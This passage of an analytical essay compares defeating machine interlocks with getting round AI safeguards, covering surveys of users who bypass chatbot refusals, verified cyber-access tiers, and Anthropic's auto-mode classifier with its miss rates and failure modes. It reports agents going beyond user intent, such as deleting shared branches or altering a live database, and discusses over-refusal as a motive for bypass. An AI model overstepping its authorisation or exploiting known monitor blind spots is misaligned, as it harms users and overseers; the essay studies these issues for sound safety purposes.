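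These drivers mostly responded to the reminders as instructed, so it is debatable whether they defeated the monitor. But they produced the sign it was designed to detect without giving the road the attention that sign was meant to indicate. Some may have done this deliberately, and others may have slipped into it as the programmer slips into approving commands. Recordings of their behaviour can't distinguish the two. The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

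False alarms may have encouraged the habit. About half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A hand on the wheel doesn't prove that a driver is watching the road, but someone who gets reminders while driving attentively will learn to treat them as a nuisance to dismiss.

Drivers also underestimate the danger, as machine operators do. In the owner survey by Mueller and colleagues, 60% of Super Cruise users said it was safe to text on a phone with the system on, compared with 2% with it off. For Autopilot users the figures were 32% and 3%. This confidence is misplaced because none of these systems can replace the driver.

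Manufacturers may have encouraged drivers to treat partially automated cars as self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points out that television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and that the name Autopilot recalls the systems airlines use. Super Cruise does permit hands-free driving in some conditions, but the driver must still watch the road. Such advertising can lead people to think the rule isn't serious, much as a supervisor can by ignoring an open machine guard. But the three groups of owners surveyed also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't show how much of the difference in their answers comes from advertising or design.

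### Curious people and chatbots that refuse

Curiosity matters far more with chatbots than with machines. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a broadly representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these regular users (231) had tried to get something the chatbot had first refused.

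About a quarter of respondents had tried to get round a chatbot's refusal, and most of the others had never been refused. Of the 351 people who said a chatbot had refused them something, about two-thirds had tried to get round it at least once. Trying to get round a refusal therefore seems to be the normal reaction, at least among regular users, and the overall figure is only a quarter partly because chatbots seldom refused them.

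Grosse and Ebert asked these people why they did it, and 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information. People could give more than one reason, and just over half of those who had tried named each of these. In the 2006 German study, by contrast, only 3% of operators regarded defeating a safeguard as a sporting challenge. The difference isn't surprising, since a person who tests a chatbot will usually just get another refusal, while a machinist who plays with a guard may lose a finger.

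Two people added reasons of their own. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and the other said that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both cases look like over-refusals, which, like false alarms on a machine, give people with innocent aims a reason to learn how to get round the safeguard.

Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" describes most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking" does. That is fair for people who were curious or amused, but we can infer much less about those who said they wanted information. Someone planning a crime and someone asking about the side effects of a medicine could both have chosen that answer, and the questionnaire didn't list intent to cause harm as a reason. The survey therefore shows that innocent motives are common, but not how rare bad ones are.

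It also describes the chatbots and users of mid-2024. Only about 36% of the people screened used a chatbot weekly at that time, and developers have since changed their models and what those models refuse. The share of users who try to get round refusals could be higher or lower today.

People with harmless motives can still cause harm. A chatbot at work may have access to payroll records or customers' details, and an employee who is only curious can expose them as effectively as a thief. Grosse and Ebert also found no reliable way to predict who would try to get round safeguards. Men were overrepresented among those who had tried, and people who had tried rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly, but neither trait significantly predicted this in their statistical model.

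### Vulnerable and malicious users

The British survey covered only adults, so it excluded people as young as Adam Raine, who was 16. The comparison with machinists is also weakest for vulnerable users. A machinist accepts danger to get a job done, and a better guard can let her do it safely. A person in crisis may be asking for the dangerous thing itself, so a more convenient safeguard would not remove the motive. Such a person may also be less able to weigh the risk or stop and reconsider, so it would be misleading to treat their persistence as a calculated decision to do without protection.

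Designers often find it hard to tell who is asking a question. A question about an overdose could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone who intends to take one. A chatbot that refuses all of them gives the nurse and the parent a reason to get round the refusal, but one that answers all of them fails to protect the person who most needs the safeguard.

Malice is probably a more common reason for getting round an AI system's safeguards than for removing a machine guard. A machinist who removes a guard has little reason to use the machine as a weapon, because she stands next to it herself. Someone who gets a chatbot to help with fraud can harm people in another country at no physical risk. Grosse and Ebert's survey can't measure how common malice is, but they cite findings from 2023 and 2024 that actual exploits of AI systems were rare.

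Even a tiny share of malicious users can matter. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a service with 100 million users has 1,000 of them. The main way to stop hurried people from bypassing machine guards is to remove their incentives to do so. This would not stop malicious users, because they want to cause the harm that the safeguard prevents and will put up with a good deal of inconvenience to do it.

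### What is different from the factory

Time pressure, false alarms, the lack of an approved way to do the job, tolerant managers and underestimated danger lead people to bypass safeguards on AI systems, as they do on machines. However, the consequences of a single bypass can be very different.

Defeating an interlock affects only one machine, and in the 2006 study it took about 12 minutes on average. A way round a chatbot's refusals takes almost no effort to copy, and anyone who comes across it can use it without understanding why it works. Grosse and Ebert cite earlier research that found jailbreaks circulating outside the laboratory. Making a chatbot's safeguard difficult to defeat therefore deters people less than it would on a machine, because one skilled person can do the difficult part for thousands of others. However, the developer of an online chatbot can correct the weakness for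 every user at once, which a manufacturer can't do when its machines are in hundreds of factories.

Defeated safeguards are also harder to notice in AI systems than in machinery. A safety officer who walks through a factory may notice a substitute actuator or an open guard, but a user who rewords a question leaves the chatbot unchanged. Fortune notes that employees' use of personal AI tools is often invisible to IT departments and executives. Some evidence may still exist, since Claude Code's approval rules are in a settings file and an online service may keep a record of the conversation. But the developer often holds that record, and the employer, a user's parents or an injured stranger may not know that there is anything to look for.

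Bypassing a safeguard often puts strangers at risk, as when a nurse skips a barcode check and endangers a patient. An employee who uploads a customer's file exposes the customer. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to change a live database, where a mistake could affect anyone who depends on the data.

Experience may not teach people to stop getting round an AI system's safeguards, because they may never see the consequences. A machinist who nearly loses a finger has a strong reason to close the guard next time, but an employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot may never find out what happened to the records.

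## How do designers respond, and what works?

Machine designers are supposed to first remove people's reasons for defeating a safeguard, and to make it harder to defeat only if a reason remains. The same order makes sense for most AI safeguards, but researchers have rarely measured whether it leads fewer users to defeat them. Some of the most detailed figures are about Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in a test by its maker, Anthropic.

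### The procedure for interlocks

The chapter on the motive for defeat in ISO's interlock standard, ISO 14119, sets out a procedure and then additional measures, according to a contents list from DIN, the German standards body. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an article by a supplier of interlocks, explains the procedure as it stood in the previous edition:

1. Take the basic measures. The designer follows the standard's rules for choosing and installing the interlock. For example, a non-contact switch without coding is acceptable only where the designer can expect nobody to defeat it.
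2. Ask whether anyone would have a reason to defeat the interlock. If not, the designer can stop here.
3. Remove or reduce the reason. This may mean changing the design, or adding an operating mode for setup, tool changes, fault-finding, maintenance or watching the process. If it works, nothing more is necessary.
4. If a reason remains, make the interlock harder to defeat.

For the fourth step, DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) suggests hiding the switch, fixing the actuator so that nobody can detach it, and giving each switch an individually coded actuator. ISO calls coding "low-level" if it has at most nine variations and "high-level" if it has more than 1,000. With high-level coding, a spare actuator from another machine is unlikely to work.

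The control system can also check for signs that a safeguard has been defeated. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends checking, where appropriate, whether the signals from a safeguard fit the work the machine is doing. For instance, if an operator has to open a door to load each workpiece, a signal showing the door shut all day is suspicious.

### One task: setting up a machine

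The second step requires the designer to judge what a worker would gain from defeating the interlock. The German accident insurers' research institute developed a matrix for this that is now part of ISO 14119, according to *MaSeM*, DGUV's page on the matrix's web version.

The assessor considers one safeguard at a time and lists every task that people do in the area it protects. Someone who knows the machine then answers three questions about each task:

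- Does the machine's operating mode allow this task?
- Can a worker do the task without defeating the safeguard?
- If the safeguard weren't there, what would the worker gain, such as faster work or a better view?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the incentive to defeat the safeguard is high and the third question is unnecessary. Otherwise, the assessor marks each possible benefit as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). Any + or ++ means that an incentive is present, and if every benefit is marked 0, the incentive is low.

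Suppose the machinist's machine runs only with its guard closed, and she can't see well enough to set it up that way. The matrix might look like this:

| Task | Possible without defeat? | Benefit of defeat | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Yes | 0 | Low |
| Clearing metal chips | Yes | + (faster) | Present |
| Setup | No | Not rated | High |

The guard's overall rating is the worst of these ratings, which is high. DGUV doesn't allow assessors to average the tasks, because a worker who defeats a guard for a rare job may never restore it. A machine with a high rating fails the EU's basic safety requirements, so its maker isn't allowed to give it a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a machine meets them.

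The designer can fix the main problem by adding a setup mode, in which the machine moves with the guard open but only at a safely limited speed. The machinist might choose this mode with a selector switch and control the movements from a hand-held device. Owners can sometimes add this mode to an old machine, as DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) points out.

With the new mode, the machinist no longer has to defeat the guard to set up the machine, but the rating may fall only to "present". If the slow speed adds half an hour to each setup, the machinist still has a reason to defeat the guard and work at full speed. DGUV says that people defeat safeguards even on machines that have safe modes, because those modes restrict them in other ways. The designer should therefore check whether a higher speed would also be safe before going on to the fourth step. The new mode also needs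 its own protection, since someone might use it for normal production to avoid closing the guard.

The matrix gives the same result for one + as for several ++ marks, so it doesn't distinguish a minor convenience from a large time saving. It also doesn't predict whether anyone will act on the incentive. DGUV acknowledges that this also depends on the pressure on individual workers and on whether the company tolerates the defeat of safeguards.

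### Why remove the motive first?

If a machinist can't do her job with the guard closed, a stronger switch doesn't solve her problem. She may defeat the switch another way, remove the whole guard or ask a colleague in maintenance to help. Fortress Safety argues that hardening alone only moves the problem elsewhere. Hardening also works mainly against methods the designer thought of, whereas a worker with no reason to defeat a guard is unlikely to look for new ones.

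This argument fits the evidence on why workers defeat safeguards, but that evidence shows only that bad design and defeat are correlated. To find out how much a new operating mode helps, researchers would have to count defeated safeguards before and after introducing it.

The available evidence on results is weak. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports an overall satisfaction score of 82% from the five safety practitioners who tried the Canadian spreadsheet, but it didn't measure whether defeat became less common after the tool was used. Half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study had a CE mark, so the mark doesn't guarantee that a machine's safeguards will be left in place. To judge whether the rules help, we would also need to know how many of the machines without defeated safeguards had the mark.

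Defeat may have become less common in metalworking since 2006, when respondents estimated that almost 37% of safeguards were defeated. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, the German version of the recent survey report, puts the share of machines in wood and metal processing with defeated safeguards at 29.6%. The English version gives 39.6%, so one of them must contain a mistake. If the German figure is right, there has probably been a decline. Standards and regulations addressed the problem more in those years, but factories also changed in many other ways.

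Survey respondents also chose the measures they thought would do most to prevent defeat. The most popular answer, chosen by 72.4%, was "intelligent" safeguards, such as controls that recognise defeat or cameras that can tell a person from a machine. Safeguards that are harder to defeat came next among the technical measures (53.5%), ahead of safeguards that are easier to use (41.5%). Among the measures employers can take, 66.9% of respondents chose a clear commitment by management against defeat.

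These are opinions, not measured effects. Most respondents were safety professionals, who may think first of better control, while machinists might have ranked ease of use higher. The 72.4% also can't be read as support for detection alone, because a camera that can tell people from machines may cause fewer unnecessary stops.

Even if removing the motive comes first, designers may still need to harden a safeguard once the motive seems to be gone. Fortress says no additional measures are needed in that case, but DGUV warns that people may defeat a safeguard for a small benefit if doing so takes little time or material. DGUV's view seems more sensible, since a designer can't foresee every task and a hidden switch needn't get in anyone's way.

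### Needless refusals and verified access

When a model refuses harmless requests, it gives users a reason to get around its safeguards. Developers can reduce this motive by training the model to refuse fewer such requests, but this is difficult because some requests, like the question about an overdose, are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

Computer security raises the same problem, since either a hospital's security team or an intruder might ask whether a flaw in the hospital's software would let someone in. Anthropic's standard models help anyone review code and fix known flaws, but the company's filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is exploitable. By the German matrix, researchers have a high incentive to get round a refusal if they can't do this work otherwise.

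OpenAI and Anthropic both respond with verified access, a form of authorised override in which approved professionals get a model that refuses less. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), along with stronger basic safeguards for everyone. It then released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less legitimate security work than the standard model, and began expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

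TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI added separate "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its security project, in August. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest model in the series in November 2026. The model finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

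Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

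Applicants must prove their identity. Individuals do this with a passport or similar document and perhaps a live selfie. Anthropic normally keeps applicants' data to check for misuse. It bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and it can withdraw access.

These checks are necessary because a verified name doesn't prove good intentions, and somebody could steal an approved account. But a legitimate researcher who has to wait, or whom Anthropic turns down, has as much reason as before to get round the refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions in October 2026. Independent researchers can't get the higher levels at all, and Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.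 Even approved users may still have permitted work refused.

Verified access helps professionals who can prove their occupation, but a person in distress has no comparable credential to show that an answer would be safe. For vulnerable and malicious users, developers have to rely more on the quality of the safeguard itself.

### How auto mode reviews an agent's actions

Unnecessary permission prompts are the other main annoyance that AI designers can remove. Anthropic's auto mode is meant to remove most prompts while still checking the actions that matter. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

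Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can inspect and undo them. Shell commands, access to websites, changes to files outside the project and almost everything else go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block the action.

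The classifier has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code on his own computer. The agent finds similar branches on a shared server and tries to delete those too. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the request was too vague to authorise it.

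The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from this input so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so the programmer usually doesn't have to intervene.

The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about the actions the first stage blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

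| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 in 1,000 to four, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of the dangerous actions in the test, though with only 52 cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

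A designer can hide a machine's safety switch or give it a better code without slowing the machinist's work. An AI filter, however, has to distinguish harmful actions or requests from harmless ones, and a stricter filter usually blocks more of the harmless ones too. Making the filter stricter can therefore give users a new reason to defeat it, unless the designer also makes it more accurate.

Giving a classifier more context can make it more accurate. During a two-week collaboration with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those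 it had previously caught. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

Auto mode also limits how far users can weaken the review. It keeps their narrow approval rules and sets aside the very broad ones, though Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules can't be complete. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. The user can still run the command personally or leave auto mode, which restores the broad rules. An organisation can add its own forbidden actions.

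### Does it work better than asking people?

Anthropic tested auto mode on the dangerous commands from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped a smaller share as they saw more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode blocked 800 of the commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. A person who reviews prompts as these testers did therefore adds almost no protection to auto mode.

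A more careful person might add much more. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something, and they might have recognised danger more easily in a project they knew. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often ambiguous. The experiment is good evidence that people miss obvious dangers when they have many prompts to approve, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to programmers at work.

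Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

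This comparison uses real work, but it includes only sessions that had already looked suspicious, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 in auto mode, the percentages above would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Programmers also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or done less risky work.

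Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests and had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent test with programmers working on their own projects would be more convincing. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement over no checks, but says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when a mistake could damage important systems.

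Auto mode could also reduce defeat if it makes people less inclined to turn the checks off. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted it because frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards doing so. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, but this doesn't show how many engineers have stopped bypassing the checks. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started without permission prompts. If auto mode removes the motive for bypassing the checks, as intended, that share should now be falling.

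## Who is morally responsible for the harm?

However good the design, some people will still defeat safeguards, and sometimes they or others will get hurt. The user then usually deserves some of the blame. It is harder to say whether the maker or the employer deserves any too. A simple argument suggests that the maker, at least, does not:

1. A free, informed and deliberate act by one person relieves earlier contributors of responsibility for the result.
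2. Defeating a safeguard is a free, informed and deliberate act.
3. So the maker of the system is not responsible for the harm that follows.

The conclusion follows if both claims above it are true, but each is true of only some users. US law has a related rule about superseding causes, but a court's ruling would not settle who is morally responsible.

### Does a free act relieve everyone who came before?

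*Causation in the Law*, a classic book by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the source of the idea that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes the passage and describes how the House of Lords relied on it in the Kennedy case. Kennedy had supplied a drug to a man who chose to inject it and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions.

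Honoré gives a reason for the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* (2001). A student who passes an exam owes something to parents, teachers and whoever paid the fees, but if all of them shared equally in the achievement, it would no longer be specially the student's. The same is true of failures. The rule also matches the way people think, though this doesn't show that it is fair. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in psychological experiments for Hart and Honoré's view that people pick out chosen acts and abnormal events as causes.

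Hart and Honoré's rule is also too narrow for the argument. Their second person "intends to exploit the situation created by the first", and in the encyclopedia Honoré says the deliberate act that breaks the causal link is one designed to bring about the outcome. That describes a fraudster who tricks a chatbot into writing a convincing scam letter, but not the machinist, who meant to disable the switch without meaning to injure anyone. Honoré accepts that an abnormal later act can also break the link, but the German surveys suggest that defeating a guard during setup is quite ordinary.

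The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the rule altogether. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he held that the more predictable an act is, the less it cuts off the responsibility of whoever acted earlier, even if the act is voluntary. He also thought it mattered how strong a stimulus the earlier person supplied. If the stimulus would have moved almost anyone, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it, but if a slight annoyance sets someone off, the explanation lies mostly in that person's character. By this test, a designer bears more responsibility when a guard makes setup impossible than when it adds ten seconds to the job.

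The article applies Feinberg's test to the English case of Wallace, in which a woman maimed a former partner in an acid attack. He later made an informed and carefully considered decision to ask doctors in Belgium, where euthanasia is legal, to end his life. The article argues that his death was still partly her doing, because only catastrophic injuries could have brought him to that decision. The jury evidently disagreed, since it convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder. If people can disagree about a case this strong, Feinberg's test is unlikely to settle the blame for a badly designed safeguard, which puts far less pressure on anyone.

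A more decisive objection concerns people whose duty is to guard against the act that occurred. Suppose a night watchman leaves a warehouse unlocked and a burglar walks in. The burglar acts freely, knows what he is doing and intends the loss. That doesn't excuse the watchman, because his job was to keep burglars out. Designers of safeguards often have a similar duty. Under ISO's standard, designers should plan for people who will try to disable an interlock, and OpenAI trained its models to respond to users who want to hurt themselves. If a maker does this badly, the user's act doesn't excuse the maker, who should have prepared for it.

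This duty extends only to reasonable precautions, so it has a limit even if a determined person with enough time can defeat any safeguard. A watchman who locked the door is not to blame if a burglar cuts through the roof. The maker is also responsible only for the kind of harm that the duty exists to prevent. In Honoré's example, a rule requires employers to fence machinery so that workers don't touch the moving parts. A worker who suffers psychological harm from the noise of an unfenced machine can't base a claim on the missing fence, even if a fence would have muffled the noise.

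### Does blaming the maker let the user off?

Several people can each deserve blame for the whole of a harm, so even if the user is to blame for all of it, the maker may be too. If two hunters independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. Honoré points out that in law, too, a party can usually be responsible for all of the harm even if it was only one of the causes. Part of the appeal of blaming the user alone comes from thinking that blame works like compensation, which has a fixed total. A victim who has lost $100,000 should not receive $200,000, so if the user pays the full amount, the maker owes nothing.

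In principle, spreading blame does not excuse deliberate wrongdoers, though some people worry that it does. A fraudster who gets past a chatbot's refusals could say that the company should have stopped him, but the company is at most to blame for carelessness, and he is no less to blame for the fraud because of it.

People seem to blame a user somewhat less when a developer is also at fault. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a fictional AI system that stole money from bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate 0 to 100 scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. Even so, ratings of the user fell when the story included a negligent developer, though they fell less for a user who had ordered the theft than for one who had only asked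 the AI to make money. Participants also blamed the user who ordered the theft significantly more than the developer who had released the system despite knowing the danger. Deliberate wrongdoers therefore seem to escape only a little blame when others are also at fault.

### Is defeating a safeguard a free and informed act?

Glanville Williams, a criminal law scholar who accepted Hart and Honoré's rule, set out when a later person replaces an earlier one as the responsible party. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the later person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not acting under pressure that the earlier person caused. Many people who defeat safeguards don't meet all these conditions.

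Children and people in crisis are the clearest examples of users who may not be fully responsible for what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain why. To be responsible for an act, a person must be able to recognise strong reasons against it and act on those reasons in a fair range of circumstances. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, yet be unable to. A person in a suicidal crisis may likewise see reasons to accept help but be unable to act on them, and a child may not fully grasp the reasons.

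A maker could answer that it often can't tell who is using its system, and that teenagers can make many decisions for themselves. Both points are fair, but the maker's ignorance is relevant to whether the maker is to blame, not to how freely the user acted. If the maker could not have known, perhaps nobody is to blame. But if it built a safeguard specifically for people in crisis, it should have expected such people to encounter it.

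Production pressure weakens a worker's freedom less drastically. In the 2006 German study, some operators worked in places where they were expected to defeat the safeguard. If a machinist would lose her job by working at the pace a closed guard allows, she has a choice, but a poor one. Pressure short of a serious threat reduces her blame without removing it. She could still complain or slow down, and her supervisor's impatience is a weak excuse if she injures a visitor. Williams's conditions also count only pressure from the earlier person, here the maker. Deadlines come from the employer, so they are a reason to blame the employer. The maker is at fault only if it contributed something of its own, such as a design that left no safe way to do the job.

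Some users know that they have disabled a safeguard but, like many of the machine operators in the 2006 study, underestimate the danger. Whether they are "informed" depends on what they need to know. In the English case of Field, the victim drank a large amount of whisky with a companion who secretly hoped it would kill him, and the judges decided that his choice to drink was uninformed. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that he knew what he was drinking. Users who disable a safeguard probably need to know the risk to count as informed, since a person can't choose to accept a danger they don't know about.

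But users can be at fault for their own ignorance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a driver who is too drunk to drive responsibly when he crashes. He is still to blame, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a car owner who ignores clear instructions can't excuse himself by saying that nobody explained the monitor. Users are at fault for not knowing only if they had a reasonable chance to find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check what a system can do, and advertising that makes supervision look unnecessary arguably makes this harder.

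### What changes when a machine is partly in control?

Automated systems make it harder to assign blame. Some writers fear that users will be blamed too much, and others fear that no one will be blamed at all.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

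One of Elish's examples involves operators who overrode a safeguard. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut them off. Over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored recurring faults, but newspapers blamed human error. The operators shut off the pumps deliberately, but they were relying on false information from the plant's instruments.

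Companies can also disable safeguards, as Uber did in the test car that hit Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features, but Uber switched them off whenever its self-driving software was in control. Elish cites a report that the Volvo would otherwise have been expected to stop before it hit her. Yet attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had no part in that design.

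A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, so a user who defeats a safeguard isn't automatically one. A driver who fools an attention monitor had control over that act. He would become a crumple zone if the car also failed to detect a pedestrian and everyone blamed only him. Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators and the press blamed its software. Elish's cases show that blame can be misplaced, but a handful of famous accidents can't show how often this happens.

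The opposite fear is that nobody will be responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A maker passes control of a machine to its operator by explaining in a manual how it will behave. If someone uses a candle normally and burns down the house, she is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning, however, may act in ways that neither maker nor operator could predict. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the building's owner did nothing wrong, so there is a responsibility gap, with nobody responsible for the harm.

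Defeating a safeguard tends to narrow the responsibility gap. A programmer who turns off permission prompts can't complain that he lacked control over the agent, because he gave some of it up on purpose. He may not have been able to predict that the agent would delete a particular database, but he knew it would act without asking him. Similarly, a developer can't predict which wording will get past a chatbot's refusals but does know that some will. Matthias accepts that a maker may be to blame for selling a learning machine without proper warnings about its dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the gap thesis, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

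Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap by setting two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system.

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

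Someone can still control a machine whose interlock has a substitute actuator, even though the interlock no longer tracks whether the guard is closed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon still responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she is to blame. A machinist who knowingly runs a machine with the guard open is in a similar position, though her motives are better. Responsibility traces to her if she understands the danger. It may also trace to the designer, because the tracing condition requires at least one responsible person and allows more.

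A responsibility gap can still arise if one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. Suppose a developer knows how often its agent makes mistakes but considers users responsible once they turn off the prompts. The users accept responsibility but wrongly think the agent rarely makes mistakes. Neither side meets both parts of the tracing condition. Telling users the error rate before they turn off the prompts would be more useful than choosing someone to blame after an accident.

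### How do people actually divide the blame?

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame. The results still matter because jurors, managers and journalists probably assign blame in similar ways.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied people's reactions to a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may therefore react too weakly to faulty AI in these cars, and that national safety rules may work better than leaving the matter to juries. The same problem may arise when a driver defeats a safeguard such as the attention monitor and the car then fails to detect a pedestrian. Both have made a mistake, but people may pay less attention to the car's because of the driver's.

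People don't always favour the machine. In one of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado changed how much of the bank theft the user had chosen. The average blame ratings, out of 100, were:

| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the theft | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the theft | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful act. They would therefore probably judge someone harshly for getting past a refusal in order to commit fraud. They might be more lenient with a programmer who turned off approval prompts and whose agent then deleted a database without being told to.

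These ratings are a poor guide to what people deserve. When Carro and Lagnado, in another experiment, described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done the same thing. A fair judgement of the user shouldn't depend on how many components the AI has.

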